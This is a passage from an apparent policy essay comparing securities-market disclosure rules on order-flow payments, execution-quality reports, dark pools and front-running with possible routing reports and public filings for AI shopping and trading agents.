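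Chmiel (2026) reports in *Remember Robinhood's $65 Million PFOF Fine?* that options payments reached $1.004 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 23.6% on the previous quarter and above $1 billion for the first time. Robinhood opened its platform to outside AI agents in the same quarter, but the reports can't show how much of the rise came from them. The payment totals also include rebates from exchanges, which are a different kind of payment. According to Global Trading's *Payments for US retail flow reach record high*, all of the $12.6 million that Interactive Brokers received for options orders in the first quarter of 2025 was rebates.

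### The prices customers get

Rule 605, which dates from 2000, covers the quality of trades. For most of its history it applied only to the venues that filled orders, such as exchanges and wholesalers, not to the brokers customers choose between. Each venue published a monthly file of statistics, which Nathanson calls "absolutely impenetrable" for an ordinary investor.

The SEC (2024) amended the rule in March 2024. Large brokers now have to report too, which in practice means those with at least 100,000 customer accounts that trade shares. The statistics now cover fractions of a share and odd lots (orders for fewer than the standard 100 shares), and they measure speed in milliseconds. They also include the effective spread as a percentage of the quoted spread (80% for the wholesaler's customer in the earlier example). Each firm also has to publish a short summary on a free website, in a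 standard format that both people and software can read.

The SEC first told firms to comply by 14 December 2025, then moved the date to 1 August 2026, according to its order in the Federal Register (2026). The first monthly reports, for August, were due before the end of September (FINRA, *Information Notice 6/17/26*, 2026). At the start of December 2026, only about three months of data exist, too little to tell whether customers or brokers have changed their behaviour in response.

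The amendments could eventually expose some trades like those Robinhood's agents place. According to the same SEC order, a broker that fills fractional orders from its own account is generally acting as a market maker and must report on those orders, unless it fills them only to help customers sell fractions left over from dividends. However, Rule 605 leaves out "not held" orders, as the quarterly report does, and Robinhood Financial already excludes dollar and fractional orders from its percentages for held orders. Whether a $200 purchase of Ford appears in the new statistics may depend on how the broker classifies it.

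Timing is a bigger problem. If a customer leaves a trigger with the broker, the amended rule measures the result from when the order could trade. If the customer leaves it with an outside agent, measurement starts only when the agent sends the order. Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy $200 of Ford if the price falls 2%. The price falls that far at 1:15 p.m., but the agent doesn't notice until 2:00, when the price has risen 0.5%. The delay costs the customer about $1. If the shares trade at $10 and the broker gets a price improvement of 0.2 cents a share, the customer saves 4 cents. The broker's report would include that saving but not the $1 lost to the delay.

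### Robinhood's statements to its customers

The SEC's best-known case on payment for order flow was about marketing. In December 2020 it found that Robinhood had made misleading statements and omissions about these payments between 2015 and late 2018. For years, the website's FAQ page on how Robinhood made money did not mention the payments, its largest source of revenue. The SEC also found that the site falsely claimed from October 2018 to June 2019 that Robinhood's execution quality matched or beat that of its competitors.

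The SEC's order describes how the prices got worse. Trading firms told Robinhood that paying the broker more meant giving customers less price improvement, and that customers typically got about 80% of the money. Robinhood negotiated roughly the reverse. If a trading firm had $1 to give up on an order, a customer elsewhere would get 80 cents of it and a Robinhood customer 20 cents. The Robinhood customer lost 60 cents but saved a commission of perhaps $5. On an order ten times the size, the customer lost $6 and saved the same $5, ending up $1 worse off.

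The SEC calculated that Robinhood's inferior prices cost customers $34.1 million in total, even after allowing for the commissions they saved. Robinhood paid $65 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

Rule 606 already required Robinhood to publish its payments every quarter during those years, but the reports did not include the prices that customers got. This made the claim about matching competitors very hard for an outsider to check. Robinhood's *Our execution quality* now makes a more modest claim, that most orders trade at the best publicly quoted price or better, and the company publishes statistics from an outside firm. A broker could meet that standard and still get worse prices than its rivals, since the rivals may beat the public quote by more.

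### Whether the reports work

Until this year, customers could not use the reports to find out whether another broker would have got them a better price. They could look up a broker's wholesalers in its Rule 606 report and then each wholesaler's results under Rule 605, but Ernst and Spatt point out that this fails if a wholesaler gives different brokers different prices. Suppose a wholesaler improves the price by 0.8 cents a share for one broker's customers and by 0.2 cents for another's, on equal volumes. The wholesaler's report shows an average of 0.5 cents, which makes the first broker look worse than it is and the second look much better.

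An experiment confirmed that wholesalers treat brokers differently. In *The 'Actual Retail Price' of Equity Trades*, Schwarz, Barber, Huang, Jorion and Odean (2022) placed about 85,000 market orders through six accounts at five brokers, making identical trades through the accounts at the same time. Differences in price therefore came from the broker and from how the wholesalers treated it. The average cost of buying a share and selling it again, before commission, ranged from 0.07% of its value in the best account to 0.46% in the worst, or from 70 cents to $4.60 on a $1,000 purchase.

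Nathanson reports that the researchers concluded payments for order flow were too small to explain the gap and were unrelated to the prices brokers' customers got. The researchers suggest that wholesalers compete harder for brokers with many orders, and that some brokers' customers are less likely to trade just before a price moves. Some brokers may also care more about speed or reliability than price.

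This finding is a problem for a system that concentrated on disclosing payments, because payments did not help predict prices in this sample. Five brokers are too few to rule out a weak relationship, and the finding does not contradict the SEC's case against Robinhood, which was about unusually high payment rates in an earlier period. But it does suggest that customers would not reliably have got better prices just by avoiding brokers that take payments.

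Even the brokers told the researchers that they could not have predicted their own ranking. That seems like the strongest evidence against the old reports, since brokers have specialist staff and a professional duty to study execution quality.

Nathanson offers an explanation of why brokers don't disclose more voluntarily. A broker could publish the prices it gets from each wholesaler, but a rival could take those figures to the same wholesaler and demand equal treatment. The broker also doesn't know what its rivals get, so it can't tell whether publishing would win it customers or embarrass it. Customers also want different things. In early 2019, on orders for fewer than 100 shares, Virtu improved the price by an average of 58 cents an order and Citadel by 54 cents, but Citadel improved 96% of the orders and Virtu only 87%. A broker could defend choosing either wholesaler. Nathanson would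 require brokers to explain such trade-offs for each wholesaler.

The amended Rule 605 does part of this. The two brokers in the example above would now report their own results, 0.8 cents and 0.2 cents, so customers could compare them. Customers still would not see how each wholesaler treated the broker, and they would have trouble telling a careless broker from one whose clients are unusually well informed, since wholesalers offer worse prices to both.

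The reports are weakest for options, the main source of the payments. Rule 605 has no equivalent for options. Ernst and Spatt compare a customer who puts $1,000 into a $25 share with one who puts $1,000 into a $5 option. The first buys 40 shares, and the broker receives about 8 cents. The second buys contracts covering 200 shares, and the broker receives about 80 cents. At the rates Ally received in April 2026, the broker would receive about 9 cents and 99 cents.

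Payments for options orders also differ a lot between brokers. In the second quarter of 2025, market makers paid 56 cents a contract for Robinhood's orders, 40 cents for Schwab's and 35 cents for Fidelity's, according to Global Trading's *Robinhood, Schwab led US$340m retail order flow payment bonanza in May*. Robinhood's customers might trade in ways that are more profitable for market makers, or they might be getting worse prices. Without execution reports for options, the public can't tell which.

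There is some evidence that the payments affect options prices. Every US options trade must take place on an exchange, and some exchanges appoint one firm as the designated market maker for the options on a given share. If that firm is quoting the best price, it can fill the first five contracts of any order it sends to the exchange, even if others quoted that price first. A firm that pays brokers for orders therefore has little reason to quote a better price, because it would have to fill those orders at that price. Ernst and Spatt found wider spreads on exchanges where the designated market maker pays for order flow than on exchanges where it doesn't.

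### Banning the payments instead

Since 2024, EU law has banned payment for order flow, in which an investment firm takes money from a third party for sending small investors' orders to a particular venue. Countries where brokers already relied on these payments, notably Germany, could temporarily exempt those brokers, but the last exemptions expired on 30 June 2026.

A ban has the advantage of working even if nobody reads the disclosures, but it can be expensive for some brokers and their customers. The payments made up 53.3% of the US broker Webull's revenue in 2025. Webull would have to replace that money, probably with commissions, subscriptions or a larger share of the interest on customers' cash. Commissions would tend to hurt customers who make many small trades and might benefit those who make a few large ones.

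A ban on payments from third parties might not change where orders go, since US brokers that take no payment also use wholesalers. It also does not cover a firm that fills orders from its own account, because no third party pays it.

Ernst and Spatt suggest capping the payments as a compromise. A cap would keep most of the income that supports free trading while cutting the highest rates, which are in options. But a cap per share would only partly remove the incentive to promote options. With a limit of 20 cents per 100 shares, the $1,000 options purchase would earn the broker 40 cents, still five times as much as the share purchase. To remove the incentive entirely, the cap would have to be a percentage of the money invested.

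The case for banning or capping payments is strongest where they could influence what the customer buys. Execution reports compare an order's price with other prices for the same order, so they can't show what the customer would have ordered if an app or AI agent had not promoted options.

It is uncertain how far the EU ban covers AI agents. Passing on a client's orders is an investment service under EU law, so a Provider whose agent does this commercially might need authorisation and fall under the ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers a chatbot that takes a referral fee for recommending one broker over another. The ban does not apply to shopping.

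### What an advertising label leaves out

For shopping, the nearest US equivalent to these disclosures is advertising law. Under the endorsement guides of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, anyone who recommends a product should clearly disclose any connection with the seller, such as a free sample or a commission, that could affect how much weight people give the recommendation. This is why review websites carry notices about affiliate links, which earn the site a fee when a reader follows one and buys something.

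Chatbots rarely keep the notices when they use those reviews to write an answer. Pachal (2026), in *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem*, cites a study of the sources used in answers from ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. About a quarter of the cited pages carried a commercial disclosure, and 86% of the answers cited at least one such page. Users can find the notice by following the links, but in a Pew study, Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary on only 1% of visits. Pachal doubts that copying the notices into the answers would help much, because nearly every shopping answer would then have one.

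Chatbots also carry their own advertisements. ChatGPT keeps them separate from the answer and labels them as sponsored. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it selects the advertisements itself and that advertisers do not receive the conversations. Advertisers can install an OpenAI script on their websites that sends page views and purchases to OpenAI. This may let the company tell which advertisements lead to sales, but the user sees only the label.

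An advertising label is most useful when the user can see several options. If three of ten search results are labelled, a sceptical shopper can skip them and look at the others. Even then, many people miss the labels. In one study that Pachal cites, fewer than 10% of consumers recognised online articles as advertising when the articles resembled ordinary news.

When an agent chooses a product and buys it, the user doesn't see the alternatives that a page of search results would show. Suppose the agent checks twelve pairs of headphones and buys one for $240, with a note that the seller paid a commission. The user knows about the payment but not about a similar pair that cost $200. The note gives the user a reason to suspect the choice but no other options to compare it with.

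The absence of a label can be even less informative. The seller of the chosen pair may have paid nothing for that sale, but the agent may have searched only shops that pay a monthly fee to be in its catalogue, so a cheaper shop outside the catalogue would never appear. Or the Provider may have sold the headphones from its own warehouse, in which case it earns the profit margin and has no outside payment to disclose.

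Chains of agents make payments harder to disclose. Kochar and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to book a trip. That agent delegates the booking to a travel company's agent, which contacts a hotel's agent. The user typically knows only the first agent. If the hotel pays the travel company a commission, the first Provider could truthfully state that it received no payment, and might not know about the commission.

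### A routing report for AI agents

A routing report could fill some of these gaps by covering the offers the agent passed over as well as the one it chose. Most of its parts already exist in securities law. When a user signs up, the Provider would describe how sellers pay it, as brokers do under Rule 607. With each purchase, it would state what it earned and the price of the cheapest suitable offer it rejected, which goes further than a broker's confirmation. On request, it would give the user a list of the offers it considered. Every quarter, it would publish totals for each type of product.

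The invented figures below are for one shopping agent that bought 10,000 pairs of headphones in a quarter. The second column gives the share of requests in which the agent looked at an offer from that seller.

| Seller | Considered | Share of purchases | Provider's income per $100 of sales | Average price above the cheapest suitable offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own stock | 90% | 45% | $20 (its margin) | 6% |
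| Seller A | 60% | 30% | $8 | 9% |
| Seller B | 60% | 15% | $2 | 2% |
| All sellers that pay nothing | 70% | 10% | $0 | 1% |

The agent chose Seller A in half of the cases where it considered A, and Seller B in a quarter of the cases where it considered B. A pays four times the commission that B does, and its buyers paid a larger premium over the cheapest offer. The agent chose sellers that pay no commission in about one case in seven. These figures do not prove that the agent steers users for money, since A may make better headphones and the Provider may deliver faster. But a competitor, journalist or regulator could use them to decide where to look, which a label on each purchase would not allow.

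The last column is the easiest to manipulate. Shopping has no official best offer, so the benchmark is the cheapest suitable offer the agent itself found, and an agent that searches only a few expensive shops would score very well. The Provider also decides what counts as suitable. The report would at least need to list which shops the agent searched and what each shop paid to be included.

Outsiders could check the results with the method Schwarz and colleagues used on brokers, giving the same request to several shopping agents at the same time, with similar user profiles, and comparing the total prices. This would be fairly cheap and needs no cooperation from the Providers. The comparison is less clean than in the stock experiment because the agents may buy different headphones, so the researchers would have to request an exact model or find a way to compare quality. A Provider might also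 recognise the test accounts and treat them better than ordinary ones.

The Provider itself could run a more direct test. It could take a sample of past requests, give the agent the same offers with all information about payments removed, and publish how often the choice changes. Because these models often give different answers to the same question, it would also need to repeat the requests with nothing removed. If the choice changes in 8% of cases without the payment information, and much less often when nothing is removed, the payments are probably affecting choices. The test would not detect preferences that the Provider had already trained into the model, or shops left out of the catalogue.

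The report for trading agents would need a few different columns. It should cover the period from the user's instruction onward, including the average delay before the order reached a broker and how far the price moved during that delay. It should name the brokers that received the orders and give any money they paid the Provider. It should also separate trades the user requested from trades the agent suggested, and give the share of options in each group. If options made up 5% of requested trades and 30% of suggested trades, that would be worth investigating, especially if the Provider earned more from options.

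The simplest change would be for the SEC to require brokers to list orders from AI agents as a separate category in their existing reports under Rules 605 and 606. Investors could then see whether agents' orders get worse prices than other customers' orders. Brokers that give agents their own accounts, as Robinhood does, can already identify most of these orders.

Publishing commission rates might also help sellers outbid each other. If Seller B learns that A pays 8%, it knows exactly what rate to beat. Publishing income in bands, such as 0–2% and 5–10%, would make exact matching harder but would also tell users less. Charging every seller the same rate would avoid this problem, but the report would still need the price column, because the Provider would still have an incentive to favour expensive products and its own stock.

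## Hidden liquidity and what closed trading venues must reveal

Publishing an order can hurt the person who placed it, so stock markets let investors trade without displaying what they want to buy or sell. Traders call these orders hidden liquidity because they can be filled but don't appear in public quotes. Many go to private venues whose operators can see them. After several operators misled their customers, the SEC required these venues to publish how they work, though the orders themselves stay secret. An AI assistant that collects shoppers' requests and sellers' private offers would be in much the same position as a venue operator.

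### Why a large investor hides an order

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 100,000 shares. The best bid is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.02, but only 2,000 shares are offered at $10.02. If the fund posts its whole order on an exchange, other traders can buy ahead of it. If that raises the fund's average price by 5 cents a share, the fund pays $5,000 more. The fund can split the order into 50 pieces, but that takes time, and other traders look for the pattern.

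A dark pool is a private trading venue that does not display its orders. If the fund sends its order for 100,000 shares there and an insurance company sends an order to sell 60,000, the pool can match 60,000 shares at the midpoint of the public quotes, $10.01. Each side gets a price one cent better than the public quote and gains $600. The public learns of the trade only afterwards. The fund still has 40,000 shares to buy, and it may wait all day without finding another seller.

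Other users of the pool can still try to detect the fund. A trader sends an order to sell 100 shares, and if it fills at once, there is a buyer. A few more fills suggest a large one. The trader can then buy on an exchange and sell to the fund at a higher midpoint. Some pools make this test expensive by refusing small orders. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Pipeline Trading Systems LLC* (2011), a pool called Pipeline set minimums of 10,000 to 100,000 shares, depending on the stock. At $10 a share, a trader had to risk at least $100,000 to find out whether there was a buyer.

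Without having to test, the pool's operator can see each order's stock, direction, size and price limit, and which customer sent it. It also decides who can trade with whom, which order types to offer and whom to tell about them. The fund sees only its own trades, so it can't tell whether it bought from the insurance company or from the operator's own traders.

### Whether hidden orders damage public prices

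Trading turns information into prices, a process economists call price discovery. A dark pool takes its prices from the exchanges. If too many orders leave the exchanges, the public quotes may reflect less of what investors know, which hurts everyone who relies on them. In one survey, 71% of finance professionals thought dark pools were somewhat or very problematic for setting stock prices, according to MIT News' *How dark pools can help public stock markets*.

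*Do Dark Pools Harm Price Discovery?* (Zhu, 2013) presents a model in which a dark pool can improve public prices. Informed traders tend to want to trade in the same direction at the same time, so they crowd onto one side of the pool and often fail to trade.

Suppose a few informed traders know that a share will soon be worth $10.05. They can buy on the exchange at $10.02 and make 3 cents a share, or try the dark pool at $10.01 and make 4 cents if their orders fill. Ordinary investors have placed orders in the pool to buy 1,000 shares and to sell 1,000. If the informed traders all go to the pool, with orders to buy 600 shares, buyers there want 1,600 shares and can get 1,000, so each order has a 62.5% chance of filling. The expected profit is then 2.5 cents a share, less than the 3 cents on the exchange. If only about 333 of the 600 go to the pool, the chance is 75%, the expected profit is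 3 cents, and informed traders have no reason to switch venues.

The other 267 shares go to the exchange. Suppose ordinary investors also trade 500 shares there. Informed orders then make up 35% of trading on the exchange, compared with 19% if there were no pool. Prices on the exchange respond faster to news, but market makers widen their quotes, as they do when wholesalers take uninformed orders away. Zhu also finds that adding a pool improves price discovery but makes the exchange less liquid.

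Wider quotes can also undo the effect. If the offer rises to $10.025 and the bid falls by the same amount (ignoring minimum price steps), the informed traders make only 2.5 cents on the exchange, and all 600 shares might as well go to the pool. Zhu's conclusion holds only under certain conditions, and in an earlier theoretical model, adding a dark pool always harms price discovery.

*Dark trading and price discovery* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2015) used Australian data to test how dark trading affects the informativeness of prices. Small amounts did no harm and sometimes helped, but prices became less informative once dark trading passed roughly 10% of the value traded. Large block trades outside the exchange did no visible harm. The threshold comes from one country with its own mix of venues, so it is a weak guide to the exact level at which dark trading becomes harmful in other markets.

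US trading is far above it on the broadest measure. Off-exchange venues handled 50.1% of share volume in July 2026, according to Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026), and gained another 0.39 percentage points in August, according to Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2026). Most of that volume does not go through dark pools. Rosenblatt's review of 2025, *Let There Be Light*, puts dark pools at 17.74% of US volume and all off-exchange trading at 50.61%. The rest of the off-exchange volume includes small investors' orders filled by wholesalers.

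The trades in these pools are also getting smaller. Rosenblatt reports that the share of trading done as blocks in dark pools and similar venues fell to record lows in 2025. That weakens the argument that dark pools exist for the very large trades that did no harm in Australia. But a big investor's software usually splits its order into small trades, and other traders who recognise one of them can infer that more are coming.

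The European Union limits some dark trading directly. Since autumn 2025, if more than 7% of EU trading in a share over the previous 12 months took place in dark venues at prices taken from another market, those venues must stop trading the share this way for three months. This cap replaced two limits, 4% for a single venue and 8% for the whole EU. Large orders have a separate exemption and don't count towards the cap, which protects the investors with the best reason to hide their orders.

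How well a cap on dark trading works depends on how accurately that trading is counted. In the UK, which has dropped its own cap, the Financial Conduct Authority found that dark trading in London may be up to three times as large as official data suggest. The official figures missed trades that banks and others priced from the London Stock Exchange but carried out elsewhere (Holloway 2026, *London Dark Trading Volumes Dwarf Official Figures, FCA Finds*).

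### What operators told their customers

Pipeline opened its dark pool in 2004. When a customer placed an order, the stock's symbol turned orange on other customers' screens. This showed them that someone wanted to trade a large amount, but not whether they were buying or selling. Pipeline advertised the system as "leak-proof" and "predator-proof", and told its sales staff to say that it had no trading desk trying to exploit customers' orders.

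Pipeline in fact owned a trading firm that took part in about 80% of the pool's volume from the launch until the end of 2009. The firm's traders tried to guess the direction of customers' orders from market conditions, past trades and test orders. When they thought a customer was buying, they bought the same stock elsewhere and then tried to sell it to the customer in the pool. Pipeline gave the firm a data feed that made the orange lights much easier to analyse. It refused the same feed to at least one customer because it feared the customer would exploit it.

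Most customers had signed agreements disclosing that unspecified Pipeline affiliates might trade in the pool. The disclosure was true but gave them almost no information, since they still assumed they were mostly trading with each other. Pipeline's management knew that fuller disclosure could drive customers away.

Pipeline also measured its prices in a flattering way, comparing each trade with the average market price from ten minutes before to ten minutes after. Suppose the midpoint is $10.01 when the fund places its order and rises to $10.06 over the next quarter of an hour, partly because the affiliate is buying. If the price stays there for ten minutes and the fund then pays $10.06, the price looks fair by Pipeline's measure. But the fund has paid $5,000 more for 100,000 shares than it would have at the midpoint when it placed its order. The SEC found that the affiliate's trades looked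 worse than trades between customers when measured from the time of the order, though it accepted that other factors may have caused much of the gap.

Pipeline paid $1 million, and its founder and its chairman paid $100,000 each, without admitting or denying the findings. The affiliate had made $32.2 million in trading profits from 2008 to 2010, although its running costs exceeded its trading gains over its whole life. Customers imposed a heavier penalty. Less than a month after the SEC's order, Pipeline announced that most of its clients were uncomfortable trading while the affiliate had access, according to Mondo Visione's *Pipeline Ends Affiliate's Role In Block Market, Will Divest* (2011). It cut the affiliate off and decided to sell it. Small investors rarely act on their brokers' disclosures, but professional investors did so here within weeks of learning one important fact. (ITG, another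 dark pool operator, also turned out to have a secret trading desk.)

UBS told users of its dark pool that it ranked orders by price and then by time of arrival, but the SEC (2015) found that it had also offered an order type that let a trader jump the queue for a fraction of a cent per share. If a fund was first in line to buy at $50.00, a trading firm could bid $50.002 and move ahead of it, at a cost of 20 cents on 100 shares. SEC rules generally forbid such prices to prevent this. UBS pitched the feature almost exclusively to market makers and high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to trade very rapidly. It never mentioned the feature to about eight of its roughly 35 existing subscribers.

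UBS also did not disclose a feature that protected some customers by letting orders from its own trading algorithms avoid subscribers it had labelled "non-natural", mostly the same kinds of fast trading firms. UBS did not offer this protection to other investors, who would probably have wanted it too, and some of the labelled firms didn't know about their label. When a UBS employee suggested telling one of them, a colleague replied that clients "do not need to understand how and when our algos trade against them". The SEC also found that 103 employees, mainly IT staff, could watch live orders they had no need to see. UBS paid a $12 million penalty and about $2.5 million in repaid gains and interest, again without admitting or denying the findings.

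Barclays and Credit Suisse sold protection from aggressive traders. Barclays rated the order flow of each user of its dark pool from 0 (most aggressive) to 5, and let customers block categories they did not want to trade with. It sometimes changed the ratings by hand, according to the summary of the SEC's findings reprinted in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Barclays and Credit Suisse SEC Dark Pools Settlement* (2016). Most changes moved users towards the aggressive end, but some moved aggressive traders, including Barclays' own market-making desk, into the safest categories, so customers who had blocked aggressive traders traded with them anyway. Barclays also deleted its largest aggressive user from a marketing chart that it still presented as the pool's top 100 participants.

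Credit Suisse described its ratings as objective, transparent and updated monthly. The SEC (2016) found that staff used their own judgement throughout, did not rate everyone monthly, and sometimes kept high-frequency firms out of the worst category when their scores should have put them there. A firm could also trade under several identifiers, so a bad rating on one did not stop it reaching the same customers through another.

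For about five years, Credit Suisse also sent the stock, direction, size and price of orders waiting in its pool to the system that routed its clients' other trades. A separate service called Crosslink, which drew on client orders sent to the bank's router, alerted two high-frequency firms when an order was available at a particular size and price. Crosslink carried out about 19.1 million trades, and clients' trade reports did not reveal that the other side was one of these firms.

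Barclays admitted wrongdoing and paid $70 million, split between the SEC and New York's attorney general. Credit Suisse paid $84.3 million and neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, according to the SEC's *Barclays, Credit Suisse Charged With Dark Pool Violations* (2016). Bill Singer, the securities lawyer who publishes BrokeAndBroker, dismissed such settlements as chequebook diplomacy that has never deterred large banks.

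### What a dark pool must now publish

In all these cases, the operator had to describe its venue to the SEC on Form ATS, named after "alternative trading system", the legal category that includes dark pools. Pipeline did not mention its affiliate on the form until March 2010, and customers could not notice the omission because the form was confidential.

In 2018 the SEC replaced the earlier form with a public one, Form ATS-N, for venues that trade listed shares. The filings have been on the SEC's website since 2019. Part of the form covers the operator and its affiliates: whether they trade in the pool, what advantages they have, which of their other businesses send orders there, and who can see confidential information. Another part covers how the venue works, including who may join, the types of order, the rules for ranking and matching, how the operator sorts users, and any order information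 it sends outside the venue. An operator must normally give 30 days' notice of an important change. The SEC can declare a filing ineffective, which stops the venue from operating under it.

Form ATS-N would have required Pipeline to describe its affiliate, UBS to describe its queue-jumping order type, and Barclays to describe its manual changes to ratings. The SEC does not certify that a filing is true, but publication makes a false filing riskier because customers, rivals and former employees can read it and complain.

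Form ATS-N discloses a dark pool's rules but not its customers' orders. In a current document for users of its pool, Barclays (2026) treats information about a completed trade as confidential if it contains evidence of what a customer still wants to buy or sell. Publicly reported trades and anonymous totals are not confidential. This fits the reason for hiding orders, since revealing a completed trade can harm the fund mainly when it exposes the 40,000 shares still to be traded. Since 2014, FINRA has also required dark pools to report their weekly volume in each stock, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dark Pools in Equity Trading*.

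### Venues where AI times the trades

On some venues, software already decides when hidden orders trade. Timing matters because a midpoint price can be briefly out of date. Suppose the public bid and offer rise from $10.00 and $10.02 to $10.02 and $10.04, and a fast trader reacts before a dark pool has updated its prices. The trader buys from a hidden seller at $10.01 when the midpoint is already $10.03.

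IntelligentCross, a US venue run by Imperative Execution, matches orders at separate moments, fractions of a second apart, instead of continuously. A machine-learning system adjusts the timing for each stock using the results of earlier trades, and is designed to choose moments after which the price is unlikely to move sharply against either side. The venue's Form ATS-N describes the matching schedule and the general method for setting it, but not in enough detail to calculate when the next match will happen, information that would be valuable to a fast trader.

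Exchanges can hide orders as well. Nasdaq has an order type that trades at the midpoint only after a short wait, which deters traders who profit from stale prices. The wait used to be ten milliseconds for every stock. In September 2023 the SEC approved a version in which an AI model sets the wait for each stock, normally between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds, and can change it every 30 seconds. A longer wait protects investors from stale prices but leaves more of their orders unfilled. The model is trained to balance the two through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a score.

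Because Nasdaq is an exchange, it had to publish a rule proposal, accept public comments and get the SEC's approval before using the model. The proposal set out the model's purpose, the kinds of market data it uses, and how often and how far it can change the wait. Nasdaq did not have to publish the model's internal parameters. The limits on changes to the wait are probably the most useful disclosure for customers, who can't predict the model's choices but can tell from the limits roughly how bad the worst one could be.

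A shopping assistant's ranking model is harder to describe this way because its output is a choice among products, so no simple range limits the damage. An operator could still set limits that outsiders can check, such as never paying more than 5% above the lowest price the assistant has found for an identical product.

### Offers that only an assistant can see

A shop might offer headphones to everyone at $200 and to selected users at $180 through an AI assistant. Similarly, in April 2026 Cboe introduced a hidden order on one of its exchanges that trades only with small investors' orders, so a trading firm can offer them a better price without offering it to everybody. These investors can compare that price with a public bid and offer, but a shopper has only the shop's own list price, which the shop can raise to make the private offer look generous.

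Private offers can lower or raise what people pay. Suppose the headphones cost the shop $150, and 1,000 people are interested. In the first case, 700 of them would pay $200 and 300 would pay only $180. If the shop sets a single price, it does best at $200, making $35,000 from 700 sales. If it also privately offers the other 300 a price of $180, it makes another $9,000. Those 300 people get headphones they would otherwise have gone without, and nobody pays more.

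In the second case, each group has 500 shoppers. A single price of $200 earns $25,000 and a single price of $180 earns $30,000, so without private offers everyone would pay $180. If the assistant can reach only the price-conscious half, the shop privately offers them $180, charges the rest $200, and earns $40,000. Shoppers who don't use the assistant, or whom it judges able to afford more, pay $20 extra because of an offer they never see. Published totals of private discounts would look the same in both cases, showing that some users saved $20 on a $200 product.

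Hiding the buyer's request has a stronger justification, because it stops sellers from setting a price to match the buyer's budget or deadline. A collector looking for one rare guitar and a company that needs 400 laptops by Friday have the same problem as the pension fund. An assistant could copy Pipeline's orange light, a good idea that Pipeline ran badly. It would tell sellers that someone wants headphones with certain features, but they would have to make offers without knowing the buyer's budget, identity or deadline.

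Sellers would try to find the limit anyway. A shop could offer the headphones at $190 and, if the assistant refuses, try $180. It could also send offers it never intends to honour. The assistant could make this harder by accepting only one binding offer per seller for each request, much as a minimum order size makes testing a dark pool expensive. But a shop that can't revise its price may leave itself a larger margin.

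As with private routing, the operator still sees the request. If the assistant's owner also sells headphones, it knows the user's budget while other sellers have to guess, so users need to know whether the owner is competing for the sale.

### What a public filing should cover

Like Form ATS-N, a filing for AI assistants could have the Provider publish its rules while keeping live requests and offers private.

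| Subject | Publish | Keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and affiliates | Whether they sell through the assistant, and what they see that other sellers don't | Names of individual staff with access |
| Sellers | Who may make private offers, on what terms and for what fees | Offers still open |
| Requests | Which details of a request sellers receive | The requests themselves |
| Choice of product | The aim, the types of input, whether payments count, any fixed limits, and when staff override the result | Exact weights and thresholds |
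| Policing | What counts as abuse, and what happens to sellers who commit it | The signals that reveal it |
| Results | The quarterly figures from the routing report, plus the share of sales from private offers | Totals that cover very few buyers |

A regulator or an independent auditor would need to see both columns, because Barclays and Credit Suisse departed from their descriptions in their overrides and thresholds. The SEC does this job for US stock trading. No agency has a comparable job for shopping assistants, although the FTC could act against a Provider whose published description was false.

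Publishing exact weights would invite manipulation. If sellers knew that an assistant prefers any product with at least 4.5 stars from 200 reviews, some would buy the reviews. Fast trading firms could similarly evade a published threshold for "aggressive" trading, for example by splitting their orders between identifiers. The Provider therefore has a real reason to withhold some details, but UBS gave a similar reason for its secrecy. An employee deleted the undisclosed features from a marketing presentation, calling them "very proprietary", while colleagues were explaining one of them to favoured traders.

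A workable rule is that the Provider may keep a detail secret only if it withholds that detail from everyone who could profit from it, including its own affiliates and the sellers that pay it most. The trading venue Pipeline failed to do this. It varied how long an orange light stayed on after an order had gone, so that nobody could infer too much from the light. Pipeline told customers about the variation and sensibly kept the range secret from them, but it gave the exact range, about one to two minutes, to its own trading firm.

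Publishing results could expose users even with names removed. If a quarterly table shows that two people in a small region bought a particular medical device through the assistant, their neighbours may be able to identify them. Suppliers might infer that a company is hiring from a table showing a sudden rise in its laptop purchases. The Provider can combine small groups and publish after a delay, as FINRA does with dark pool volumes. The list of offers each user can request should also include rejected private offers, once the purchase is complete and those offers have expired.

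## Limits on using what the intermediary has seen

Even if a broker discloses its conflicts of interest, US rules limit what it can do with a customer's order. It can't trade ahead of most customers, and it must keep information about their orders from staff who trade for the firm. Two enforcement cases suggest that firms find it easier to write this separation into a policy than to maintain it.

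### Trading ahead of a customer

FINRA's *5270. Front Running of Block Transactions* bars a broker that knows of an imminent block trade, usually 10,000 shares or more, from trading the same share first. The ban applies even to a block split into small pieces if the whole trade could move the price. It lasts until the entire trade has finished and appeared in the public record, or until the information is out of date. It also covers options on the share and trades by customers or affiliates whom the broker has tipped off.

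FINRA suspended one broker for 18 months for tipping off customers about upcoming block trades. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Suspends Broker for Sharing Block Trade Information*, those customers placed 111 orders ahead of the block trades, and the broker earned $127,549 in commissions on those orders. In 35 cases institutional investors got worse prices, which cost them about $71,000 in total. The firm repaid that amount, and the broker gave up the commissions and paid a $7,500 fine.

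FINRA's *5320. Prohibition Against Trading Ahead of Customer Orders* protects smaller orders. Suppose a broker holds a customer's order to buy 500 shares at $10.00 or less, and buys 300 shares for itself at $9.99. It must immediately sell the customer 300 shares at $9.99 or better. This duty doesn't apply if the broker pays at least a cent more than the customer's limit, here $10.01, so it can't get ahead of the customer by paying a tenth of a cent more, as UBS's favoured traders could.

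Large customers get weaker protection. For institutions, and for most orders of 10,000 shares or more, a broker may trade ahead if it says so in writing every year and offers the customer the chance to opt in to the rule's protection. It can treat silence as consent. A broker may also buy shares in advance to fill a customer's block order if it limits the harm and has the customer's consent, which can again be silence. But a broker that knows about an ordinary investor's order for 500 shares cannot trade ahead of it just by disclosing that it does so.

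FINRA's rules bind only its member firms, so they don't cover the AI company in the Ford example. Rule 5320 starts to protect the customer when a broker accepts the order at two o'clock, four hours after the AI company learned of it at ten.

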